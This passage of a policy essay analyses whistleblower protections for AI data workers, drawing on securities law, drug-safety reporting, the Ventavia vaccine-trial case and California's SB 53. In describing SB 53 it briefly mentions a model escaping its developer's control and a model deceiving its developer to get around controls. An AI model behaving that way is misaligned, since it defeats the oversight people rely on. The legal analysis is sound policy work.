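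An annotator who tells only her manager is therefore protected by section 806 at most. To get the stronger protection, she has to write to the SEC before the vendor acts against her, which is an odd incentive if the law is also meant to get companies to fix their own problems. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) says the decision probably contributed to that year's rise in tips.

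Section 806 now covers more AI developers. It applies to companies with shares registered with the SEC, and a company must register its shares to list them. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026. Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so section 806 covers its employees and, after Lawson, those of its vendors. Rule 21F-17 already applied to Anthropic when it was private.

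A developer that lists on the stock market must also publish regular reports to investors, which gives data workers more official statements to compare with what they see. But these comparisons may seldom reveal a fraud large enough to matter to investors. An investor would judge one faulty set of medical ratings against the value of the whole company, and Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gives an idea of how large that value can be.

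Workers outside the United States gain much less. A US court refused to apply Section 806 abroad in *Carnero*, so the law would probably not protect a reviewer's job in Nairobi. But a reviewer there can collect a reward if a tip to the SEC leads to a large enough penalty.

### Who finds fraud, and what rewards do

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the best-known study of how corporate fraud comes to light, suggests that insiders are worth listening to. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the SEC (7 per cent).

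Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Much health care fraud falls under the False Claims Act, which pays successful whistleblowers a share of the money recovered. The gap is large enough to suggest that rewards matter, though other differences between the industries may explain part of it.

Dodd-Frank brought whistleblower rewards to securities cases. If someone's original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects. A data worker who told the SEC that a company had made a false safety claim to investors could qualify, whether they were an employee or a freelancer.

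Rewards might also attract worthless reports. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested this for the False Claims Act in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). They found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, and that the government joined a larger share of them and a larger share ended in settlements. If the extra cases had been mostly weak, those shares should have fallen. However, a lawsuit takes a lawyer and a lot of effort, which discourages people with little evidence.

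Sending a tip to the SEC requires only an online form. The agency received about 3,000 tips in the programme's first full year and about 27,000 in the year to September 2025. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 of those 27,000 to two people, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The SEC has also permanently barred five people from the programme for repeatedly making frivolous claims for awards. In fiscal year 2025, it paid awards to 48 people and turned down 275.

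Those figures show that anyone who opens a similar channel for AI safety will need staff to sort the reports. The work could be harder than in finance, because each data worker sees so little of a project. The figures do not show that most tips were bad, since an award usually comes years after the tip and a useful tip may lead to a penalty too small to qualify for one.

Workers also cannot count on being paid. The SEC awarded $255 million in the 2024 financial year but only $60 million in the next, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the 2026 financial year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By the end of that year, it had awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower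 Report for 2026* (2026). The SEC's 2025 report describes one person who saved its staff significant time on a complicated investigation but received no payment because the agency had not collected any money.

Reporting fraud harms many people's careers. Of the employee whistleblowers Dyck, Morse and Zingales could identify, 82 per cent said they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. These were major frauds with named accusers, so people who raise smaller problems quietly probably do better.

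Legal protection did little for the first people who relied on Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6 per cent of the cases that the Labor Department investigated and 6.5 per cent of those that went to a hearing. Many lost because they had missed the 90-day filing deadline or because the law did not seem to cover their employer. Congress has since doubled the deadline, and *Lawson* established that the law covers employees of public companies' contractors, so a vendor's employee would have a better chance today.

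The SEC also accepts anonymous tips, and people who want a reward can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. Anonymity protects workers without their having to win a dispute with their employer afterwards. It may protect data workers less well, because platforms record who handled each task, and a vendor could use an answer quoted in a tip to identify the person who rated it.

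## Pharmaceuticals: a contractor's report on a vaccine trial and the duty to pass on side effects

Drug companies, like AI developers, buy much of their testing from contractors. The contractor's staff are often the first to see that something has gone wrong, and the company whose product is being tested may be one or two contracts away. Brook Jackson, who worked for a contractor on a Covid-19 vaccine trial, reported problems to her managers and then to the regulator, and lost her job the same day. US law on fraud against the government gave her no remedy. Reporting depends less on individual courage once a drug is on sale, because regulators require companies to collect and forward reports of side effects, and passing them on is part of a call-centre worker's job.

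### Eighteen days at Ventavia

In 2020, Ventavia Research Group ran three Texas sites in the trial of Pfizer's vaccine. Pfizer had also hired ICON, a larger research contractor, to oversee the testing sites. Jackson, who had more than 15 years' experience in clinical research, joined Ventavia as a regional director on 8 September.

The fullest press account of what Jackson saw is the journalist Paul Thacker's *Researcher blows the whistle on data integrity issues in Pfizer’s vaccine trial*, published in the medical journal The BMJ in November 2021. She alleged that Ventavia had falsified data, used poorly trained vaccinators and been slow to follow up side effects. She also said staff had left out papers showing who had received the vaccine and who had received the placebo, so colleagues who were not supposed to know could read them. She gave the journal dozens of documents, photographs and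 recordings. In one recording, a Ventavia executive said of the errors in the trial paperwork that "it's something new every day".

Jackson first raised her concerns with her managers, according to the allegations Judge Michael Truncale (2023) set out in *United States of America ex rel. Brooks Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. On 17 September she advised them to stop enrolling participants, and Ventavia paused enrolment that day. An executive allegedly told staff to tell Pfizer that enrolment had paused because Ventavia had reached its "bandwidth". On the morning of 25 September, Jackson called the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, and then emailed it a list of a dozen concerns, including that Ventavia targeted staff who reported problems. Ventavia dismissed her that afternoon as "not a good fit".

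No court has decided whether the call to the FDA caused the dismissal. Managers had already questioned Jackson about her photographs, and she had been criticising the sites for more than two weeks, so they may have decided to dismiss her before they knew about the call. In that case, she would still have been dismissed for raising safety concerns, but a law that protects only reports to a regulator would not cover her.

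The FDA thanked Jackson within hours, and an inspector called her a few days later. She says they spoke for several hours and that she then heard nothing more. According to Thacker, the agency inspected nine of the trial's 153 sites before fully approving the vaccine in August 2021, and none of the nine was Ventavia's.

After her dismissal, Jackson also told a doctor at Pfizer about her concerns. Pfizer later told The BMJ that it had received an anonymous complaint about Ventavia that September, had corrected problems "where necessary", and had found nothing that would invalidate the data. Ventavia did not answer the journal's questions. It told other media that Jackson had not worked on the Pfizer trial, which The BMJ says is untrue. Pfizer hired Ventavia for four more vaccine trials.

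Unlike most data workers, Jackson knew whose product she was testing, so she could call someone at Pfizer when her employer did not fix the problems. A rater on a project with a code name would not know which company to contact.

### Faults at the sites and the vaccine's effectiveness

Jackson's allegations concern how one contractor ran its sites. Even if they are all true, they do not show that the vaccine did not work, though they have often been cited as evidence of that.

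According to Jackson's complaint, Ventavia's sites enrolled about 1,500 of the trial's nearly 44,000 participants, roughly 3 per cent. The trial's estimate that the vaccine was 95 per cent effective rested on 170 cases of Covid-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Ventavia's proportional share would be about six cases. If Ventavia had recorded all six under placebo when they belonged in the vaccine group, the estimate would fall only to about 91 per cent. Truncale noted that the complaint did not identify any such case, or any safety risk that the sites had hidden from the FDA.

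Ventavia's share of the participants might have been larger. A former employee told The BMJ that the company had recruited many more people than the thousand or so Jackson had reported to the FDA, and neither company would give the journal a figure. But there is also evidence for the vaccine from outside the trial. In early 2021 Noa Dagan and colleagues compared nearly 600,000 vaccinated people in Israel with the same number of unvaccinated people, and found that two doses prevented 94 per cent of symptomatic cases.

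The alleged faults would still matter, because people who join a trial are entitled to proper monitoring after an injection and a regulator has to be able to trust the records. Similarly, a data worker could correctly report that quality checks were faked, and the model could still turn out to be safe. A protection that depended on proving the product dangerous would not cover people who had reported something true and important.

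### Why the False Claims Act did not protect her

In January 2021 Jackson sued Pfizer, Ventavia and ICON under the False Claims Act, the law that Mary Cafasso had tried to use against General Dynamics. The government had agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorised the vaccine. Jackson argued that the faults in the trial made Pfizer's invoices fraudulent.

Judge Don Willett (2026) explains how such a case works in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. The court keeps the lawsuit secret for at least 60 days while officials investigate. The government can take over the case or let the person who filed it continue. It can also step in later and ask the court to end the lawsuit, because the claim still belongs to the government. If the lawsuit succeeds, the defendant pays three times the government's losses plus penalties.

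The government declined to join Jackson's case in January 2022, and Truncale dismissed it in March 2023. He reasoned that the FDA had known of her concerns since September 2020 and had authorised the vaccine anyway, so the alleged faults could hardly have changed its decision. He later let Jackson file a revised complaint accusing Pfizer of giving the FDA manipulated data. This time the government intervened to end the case, calling her claims unfounded and contrary to public health policy. Truncale agreed, and on 13 November 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi upheld his decision in full.

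Jackson also claimed that Ventavia had retaliated against her, and this claim matters most for data workers. The Act protects "any employee, contractor, or agent", which covers freelancers more clearly than the securities law on contractors' staff does. Jackson was plainly covered as an employee, but she lost because of what she had reported. She had told her managers and the FDA about risks to patients and breaches of the trial's rules, which Truncale held was "not the same thing as complaining about defrauding the Government". Reiss (2026) reports in *Brook Jackson COVID vaccine trial fraud claim dismissal upheld* that the appeal judges agreed she had not engaged in protected activity and had not shown that Ventavia knew of any.

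The courts therefore never tested her evidence. They assumed her allegations about the trial sites were true and still found that the law did not protect her. She was an experienced auditor who had reported safety problems to the agency responsible for patient safety, but the statute would have protected her only if she had raised the subject of money.

A rater would face the same difficulty. If a developer sold a medical chatbot to a federal agency, the rater would have a claim only if they had raised a concern about fraud, such as the agency paying for expert reviews that nobody had done. A separate federal law suits safety reports better because it protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But a rater would first have to know that the project was part of a government contract.

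A Florida judge ruled that private lawsuits under the False Claims Act were unconstitutional, but an appeals court vacated that ruling on 1 September 2026, according to Littler's *Don’t Close the Compliance Manual Yet* (2026).

### Research contracts that gave the sponsor a veto

In two older disputes, companies relied on research contracts to keep scientists quiet. Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed in the late 1980s to compare Synthroid, a popular thyroid drug, with three cheaper versions. Her contract with the manufacturer barred her from publishing the data without its written consent. Boots, which had taken over the manufacturer, expected the study to show that Synthroid was better. By the end of 1990, Dong had found that all four drugs were equivalent.

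Boots attacked the study's methods for years. The medical journal JAMA accepted Dong's paper and planned to print it in January 1995, but she withdrew it after the company threatened to sue and the university's lawyers told her she would have to defend herself. The paper appeared in April 1997, after press coverage and pressure from the FDA. By then, patients and insurers had paid extra for more than six years for a brand that worked no better.

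Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from the body, in trials sponsored by Apotex. Her 1993 contract let the company control disclosure of the trial data during the trial and for a period afterwards. In 1996 she concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, and the hospital's ethics board told her to inform them. Apotex disputed her findings, ended the trials and warned her of legal action if she disclosed the risk. She told her patients and the regulators anyway. In August 1998 she published a study linking the drug to liver damage.

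Other specialists disagreed with her about the drug, and European and American regulators later approved it for some patients. But an independent inquiry in 2001 concluded that she had been right to warn patients, and that the hospital and university had failed to support her. A patient deciding whether to stay in a trial needs to know if the doctor running it is worried, even if the doctor may be mistaken.

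Both disputes led to changes in contracts. In 2001 the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals agreed to stop accepting terms that let sponsors suppress research results. The same year, the editors of about a dozen leading medical journals announced they would not publish studies whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could block publication. This gave companies that wanted the prestige of a leading journal a reason to give up their veto over publication.

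Companies could still sue. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes how the company Immune Response tried and failed to block publication of a study showing that its HIV vaccine had no effect. After publication, it sought between $7 million and $10 million from the lead investigators and their universities.

Data workers lack Dong's and Olivieri's professional standing, and they have no journals to set conditions for them, but large customers might do so. A hospital group that wanted to buy a medical chatbot could refuse to rely on the developer's test results unless the testers were free to report problems to a regulator. If a few big buyers cared enough to ask for this, they could change standard contracts without waiting for legislation.

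### How a side effect reaches the regulator

Drug safety law requires the company that holds the licence to sell a drug to report side effects, and the company extends this duty by contract to almost everyone who might hear from a patient. A right to report protects people who decide to speak up, but under a duty they don't have to make that decision, and the company is at fault if the information isn't passed on.

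Suppose a patient calls a helpline, run by an outside call centre, to ask about a discount on her tablets, and mentions that she spent two nights in hospital after a seizure. The seizure counts as an adverse drug experience even if the agent doesn't believe the tablets caused it. eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the main US rule, defines the term as anything harmful that happens to a person who uses a drug, "whether or not considered drug related", and includes a drug's failure to work.

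The agent writes down who is reporting, who the patient is, which drug she took and what happened. Under European guidance, a report with these four elements is valid. The agent then sends it to the licence holder's safety department. The call centre's contract usually allows one working day for this, and it normally requires training so that agents recognise a side effect when a caller mentions one in passing.

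Safety staff at the licence holder check whether an event is serious and whether it is unexpected. An event is serious if it involves death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if doctors had to intervene to prevent one of these. It is unexpected if the drug's official labelling does not list it. Under the US rule, a company must report to the FDA any event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of receiving the information. It must also investigate promptly and send anything new within another 15 days. Less urgent cases go into periodic reports, quarterly for the drug's first three years and annual after that.

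In Europe, the licence holder has 15 days to report any serious suspected reaction, whether or not it is unexpected, and 90 days to report any other. The 15 days also start sooner than in the US, where they run from the day the licence holder receives the information. Under the European guidance, they start when any of the licence holder's staff or contractors has the four elements, so a call centre's delay in passing on a report doesn't extend the deadline.

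A market researcher has much the same duty. If a doctor mentions a patient's bad reaction in a paid interview about brands, the researcher has to pass it on. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) took effect in the European Union on 18 March 2026. This international revision clarifies how companies should handle safety information from social media, market research and patient support programmes. The American version, the FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data*, sets a general deadline for urgent cases of 15 calendar days after "day zero", as quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

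The US rule also covers other companies named on a drug's label, such as distributors. They can report to the FDA themselves or pass serious cases to the licence holder within five calendar days. If they pass cases to the licence holder, they must keep a copy of each report and a record of when they received it, when they sent it on, and the licence holder's name and address. Call centres and market researchers are not named on the label, so this part of the rule does not bind them. Their duty to pass on side effects comes from their contracts.

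Licence holders must keep their own records for ten years, and the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if a company fails to keep records or make reports. Under the rule, sending a report does not count as admitting that the drug caused the harm, which removes one reason for staying quiet.

The system misses many side effects. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94 per cent of side effects went unreported. Those studies mostly concerned doctors and other health professionals, so they are weak evidence about call centres. In 2015, Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic found that companies had also missed the deadline for about a tenth of the serious and unexpected cases they sent to the FDA over a decade. The researchers could calculate this only because every report carries the date the company received it, and nobody could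 do the same for warnings from data workers.

### The same duty for an annotator

A rule like this would put the annotator who saw a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose of painkiller in a very different position. She would need a definition of what to report, and the drug rule can supply only part of it, because it covers side effects that have already happened and the chatbot's answer may not have hurt anyone yet. The US rules on medical devices are closer, because they require manufacturers to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody has been harmed. The equivalent for a chatbot could be an answer that would be likely to kill or seriously injure a user who followed it. As with drugs, she would not have to know why it happened or whose fault it was.

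The deadlines could follow the drug industry's. The data worker would have until the end of the next working day to report the answer, the vendor would have five days to forward her report, and the developer would have 15 days to notify an authority if the fault was serious and not already on its list of known faults. That list would serve the same purpose as a drug's label. If the developer had already reported the fault and was fixing it, her report would go into a periodic summary instead.

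Every project would also need a named recipient, such as the developer's safety team. The annotator would not have to know who the developer is, because the vendor does. A button on the task page could send the report to both companies. This would be safer than relying on the vendor to pass the report on, since it may not want to tell its largest client that its model is dangerous.

The vendor's log could contain what the US drug rule requires of a distributor: a copy of the report, the date it arrived, the date it was forwarded and the recipient. An inspector could compare this log with the developer's to look for reports that went missing between them. If the annotator also received a numbered receipt, she could prove she had given the warning without copying confidential material. The vendor would have little basis for accusing her of breaking her NDA, since she had used a form it was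 required to provide.

Routine reporting would also make retaliation harder. When every annotator on a project files reports, filing one does not mark anybody as a troublemaker, and a vendor with no reports would look suspicious. Workers would need to be paid for the time they spend reporting. On an Outlier project where workers earn nothing for a task that runs over time, ten minutes spent on a safety form could cost a worker the whole fee. The legal duty should fall on the companies, because penalties for annotators who missed something would punish the people with the least time and information.

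### Where the comparison with drugs fails

AI has no settled definition of an adverse event. Doctors broadly agree on what counts as a hospital admission or a birth defect, but they would agree much less on whether a chatbot's answer about stopping antidepressants was dangerous, since that depends on who asked and what else the chatbot said. Harms such as invasion of privacy, discrimination or encouraging a delusion are even harder to classify. A narrow definition would exclude many of these harms, while under a broad one annotators would have to make judgements that specialists dispute.

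Data workers also see faults far more often than call-centre agents hear about side effects. If a vendor's staff rated 100,000 answers a day and one in a thousand was seriously dangerous, they would file 100 urgent reports a day about a single model. Many of the answers would come from versions that the developer never intends to release. Raters are paid to find bad answers, and red teamers deliberately provoke them. A workable rule would probably have to limit urgent reports to models already in public use, and to faults that survive a developer's attempt to fix them. California already requires some developers to report critical incidents, but these are far rarer than the bad answers in a rater's queue.

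A drug also stays the same from one batch to the next, and the US form has a space for the lot number. A developer can change a chatbot several times in a month, and the chatbot can answer the same question differently a minute later. An investigator would need the exact version, the developer's instructions to the chatbot and the whole conversation. The annotator may be able to see only the conversation, so the company would have to attach the version and instructions automatically.

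Enforcement would be weaker too. The FDA can take a drug off the market because nobody may sell one without its approval. A chatbot generally needs no such approval, so a legislature would have to choose a different penalty and an authority with enough staff to read the reports. The FDA receives roughly two million reports of side effects a year and has spent decades learning to search them for patterns.

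A reporting duty would also miss some of what data workers most need to report. A form for reporting individual dangerous answers would not capture an instruction to approve answers that raters used to fail. The duty also wouldn't help much if the vendor falsified its log. Ventavia already had to report side effects and breaches of the trial's rules to Pfizer and ICON, and Jackson complained that it had hidden some of them. She therefore needed a right to report Ventavia itself to the FDA without losing her job.

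## California's 2025 AI law, which left contractors out

Brook Jackson's retaliation claim failed because she had reported dangers to patients rather than fraud. By contrast, California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, protects some people at the largest AI developers who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The bill also protected contractors until legislators removed them less than a month before Newsom signed it.

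### How contractors got into the bill

State Senator Scott Wiener first tried to protect AI whistleblowers in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful models. Its definition of an employee included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who helped assess or manage the risk of critical harm. That would have covered a freelancer hired by a developer to test whether its chatbot would help someone build a weapon, but probably not one who rated its travel advice.

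Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote in response, recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose. It noted that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and said legislators "may consider" protecting a wider range of reports. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported that the group also favoured covering contractors and third parties. The academics did not endorse any particular bill.

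Wiener was already working on SB 53 by then. Its sponsors argued that broad confidentiality agreements could keep employees from reporting safety concerns to the government, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also wanted to protect reports of conduct that was dangerous but legal.

By July the bill covered contractors as well as employees. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month, also describes a clause that would have barred large developers from using a contract to silence any company that helped them assess or manage catastrophic risks, or that company's employees. Those employees could have reported a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or the developer itself.

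This clause would have helped data workers employed by vendors more than any other in the bill. It would have let a vendor's red teamer report a dangerous model despite any secrecy terms the developer had imposed. But it restricted only the developer's contracts, so the vendor could still have fired the red teamer or tried to enforce its own NDA.

### The amendments of early September

The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a briefing for legislators on the bill's 2 September version, described protections for "employees and contractors". By 5 September, the bill no longer protected contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed their removal among the changes legislators had made "to address opposition concerns", along with a lower maximum penalty and the end of a plan for independent audits.

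The final text also limits the new protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This excludes employees without that responsibility, whereas under SB 1047 a similar test had determined which contractors were included.

It is unclear who asked for the change. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders revealing proprietary information.

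Another Encode representative told a hearing on 11 September that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Nobody at the hearing mentioned contractors. The committee's chair praised the whistleblower protections, and the bill passed 12 to 1.

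### What a covered employee can report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which became law in 2025, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done so, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). More companies have probably crossed the threshold since.

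A covered employee can report a breach of the law's own transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

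- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The annotator who saw a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose of painkiller could not use this protection even if she worked on a developer's own safety team. Bad medical advice is not on the list, and the deaths it caused would happen separately. LawAI points out that even hundreds of separate deaths might not count. The July draft also counted deaths from a "scheme, or course of conduct", though it too required a listed capability. Wiener told the September hearing that chatbots encouraging children to kill themselves "may or may not" fall within the bill's definitions, but under the final wording they almost certainly do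 not.

Covered employees get fairly strong rights. They can report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents this. If they show that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

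The law's weakest part is its penalty for retaliation. LawAI notes that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for it, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches. A developer therefore has more to fear from a lawsuit by the employee, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law's many qualifications will make such lawsuits long and expensive.

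Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation and brief their directors every quarter. Covered employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause", a stricter test. LawAI warns that an employee could use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

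### Reports made before anyone is hurt

The San Francisco Public Press and LawAI disagree about whether SB 53 protects warnings made before harm occurs. The newspaper's comparison of whistleblower laws lists such warnings as "not protected", although its article makes an exception for someone who predicts a catastrophe. LawAI says the law lets covered employees report catastrophic risks before they cause harm.

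The law's text supports LawAI. Its list of four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm, helps determine which employees the law covers and which incidents a developer must report to the state. The newspaper appears to have treated it as a list of what employees may report. A covered employee can report a risk that has not yet caused harm. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the damage would follow, though Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove its extent.

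The newspaper's wider criticism is still fair, because an employee who expects a model to kill 30 people gets no protection from the catastrophic-risk clause before or after the deaths. LawAI also worries that people will stay silent because they cannot tell whether a new and uncertain danger is large enough to qualify. A tester can judge whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but would find it much harder to estimate how many people might die.

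### What the state has received

Data workers can also report an incident as members of the public. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to provide a system through which anyone can report a critical safety incident. Reports include the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Developers must use the same system within 15 days of discovering an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

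This route is of limited use to data workers. The office must review reports from developers, but it "may" review those from the public, so it can leave a rater's report unread. Most qualifying incidents involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Someone who rates single answers is unlikely to see enough to recognise such deception.

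People who report as members of the public also gain no new protection from retaliation or an NDA. HumanSignal's freelancers could rely on the exception in their contract, but people without such an exception might have only the public policy defence.

It is too early to tell whether the system works. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must each publish an annual summary of the reports they have reviewed, and the first are due in January 2027. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the summaries will contain only anonymised totals, which may not show whether any reports came from data workers.

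LawAI doubts that the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general could do much with a serious warning. The Office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken a law.

### The older right to report a violation of law

Most data workers in California have more to gain from section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which applies to every industry, than from the 2025 AI law. Section 1102.5 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law, whether they report it to a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It also prohibits employers from adopting or enforcing a rule or policy that prevents such reports.

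SB 53 makes this older right more useful by giving developers new legal duties. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it may not make materially false statements about those risks. Any of its employees can report a breach of these duties, whether or not they work on safety. LawAI considers this increase in reportable problems the law's main success.

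A vendor's employee has the same right against the vendor, including when the report is about the developer. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a California appeal court held that section 1102.5 can protect reports of lawbreaking by third parties as well as by the employer. This is an advantage over section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley. But if the developer responds by cancelling the project, the vendor's employee may have no claim against the developer.

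Freelancers first have to show that they are really employees. California's Labor Code helps them by presuming that most workers are employees unless the hiring company proves that they work free of its control, outside its usual business and in an independent trade. HumanSignal's contract has freelancers agree that their tasks fall outside its usual business, but a judge would also look at what the company does, and a company that sells annotation would struggle to argue that annotation is not part of its business. The presumption has exceptions for some professions and business relationships, though, and a freelancer might spend months in court over employment status before anyone considered the report.

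### What xAI's tutors could do

In September 2025, Business Insider reported on the people who train xAI's chatbot, Grok, many of whom the company calls tutors. It interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, and 12 said they had come across sexually explicit material, including user requests for AI-generated sexual material involving children. These workers' accounts do not establish that xAI broke the law.

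Suppose a tutor employed by xAI in California believes the company has found illegal material of this kind and failed to report it. SB 53's protection for warnings of catastrophic risk does not apply, because the sexual exploitation of children is not one of the dangers it lists. Most tutors would probably not be covered employees either.

Section 1102.5 fits much better. Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. If the tutor has reasonable grounds to think xAI has not reported such material, the tutor can tell the police or the attorney general and sue if xAI retaliates. A tutor who reports to the National Center would be safer also telling the police or the attorney general, because the center is a nonprofit and might not count as a government agency under section 1102.5.

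The tutor would have a weaker case if a user had asked for such material and Grok had refused. The request might be evidence against the user, but the company might have done nothing wrong. Either way, the tutor should note the task number instead of copying the material, since possessing it can be a crime.

An employee of a vendor working on the same project could make the same report, and section 1102.5 would protect them from the vendor. A freelancer would have the same protection only if a court treated them as an employee. Neither has a right under SB 53 to use xAI's anonymous channel. The tutor employed by xAI probably does. LawAI thinks any employee can most likely use such a channel to report a violation of law. xAI appears large enough to be required to have one now that it belongs to SpaceX, since the revenue threshold counts the revenue of affiliated companies.

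### The same workers in New York

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, would protect all three workers better in some respects. Since 2022 it has counted independent contractors as employees if they work for an employer's business and are not employers themselves. A freelancer who rates answers for a platform therefore doesn't have to prove that they were misclassified as a contractor.

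Section 740 also protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no one has broken a law. According to LawAI, a significant danger to a single person can be enough. The annotator with the painkiller answer would have a good case in New York if her employer had told her to approve it, but SB 53 would not protect her.

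Workers normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body. They can skip this if there is an imminent and serious danger to the public, or if the conduct could endanger a child's welfare. A New York tutor could therefore go straight to the police about sexual material involving children. Legislatures count as public bodies, so the law would also cover a letter to Congress like the one from Google's raters. The law does not give the same protection to someone who goes to a newspaper.

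The vendor's employee is in the least certain position. Section 740 refers to an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", and the vendor could argue that the dangerous chatbot belongs to its client. The employee could answer that the vendor's own practice of approving dangerous answers puts people at risk. That argument would be stronger for a rater who was told to ignore a fault than for one who only noticed it.

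Section 740 also does not expressly cancel a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor sued a worker for breach of contract, the worker might still have to rely on the public policy doctrine. The law generally helps only people who work in New York, so a rater in Manila could not use it just because the developer had an office in Manhattan.

New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, originally included whistleblower protections for employees and contractors, according to the California committee's July analysis. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 relies on existing state law instead. Data workers lost less from this change than they did in California, because New York's existing law already covered contractors and reports of dangers that break no law.

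Illinois also protects reports of dangerous conduct that is legal. Since January 2025, its general Whistleblower Act has covered employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Act defines "employee" broadly, excluding only people who pass a test of independence similar to California's.

Some bills in Congress would displace state laws on AI. General whistleblower laws like these have the further advantage of being a much less obvious target than SB 53, because they also cover workplaces such as hospitals and restaurants.

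### Was the narrowing justified?

LawAI criticizes SB 53's limits but acknowledges an advantage in restricting who can report catastrophic risks. The people responsible for handling critical incidents are often best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. The restriction also spares a small state office the mass of tips that the SEC has to sort.

Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use that protection unfairly against the companies. He also said that Encode took developers' concerns about trade secrets seriously.

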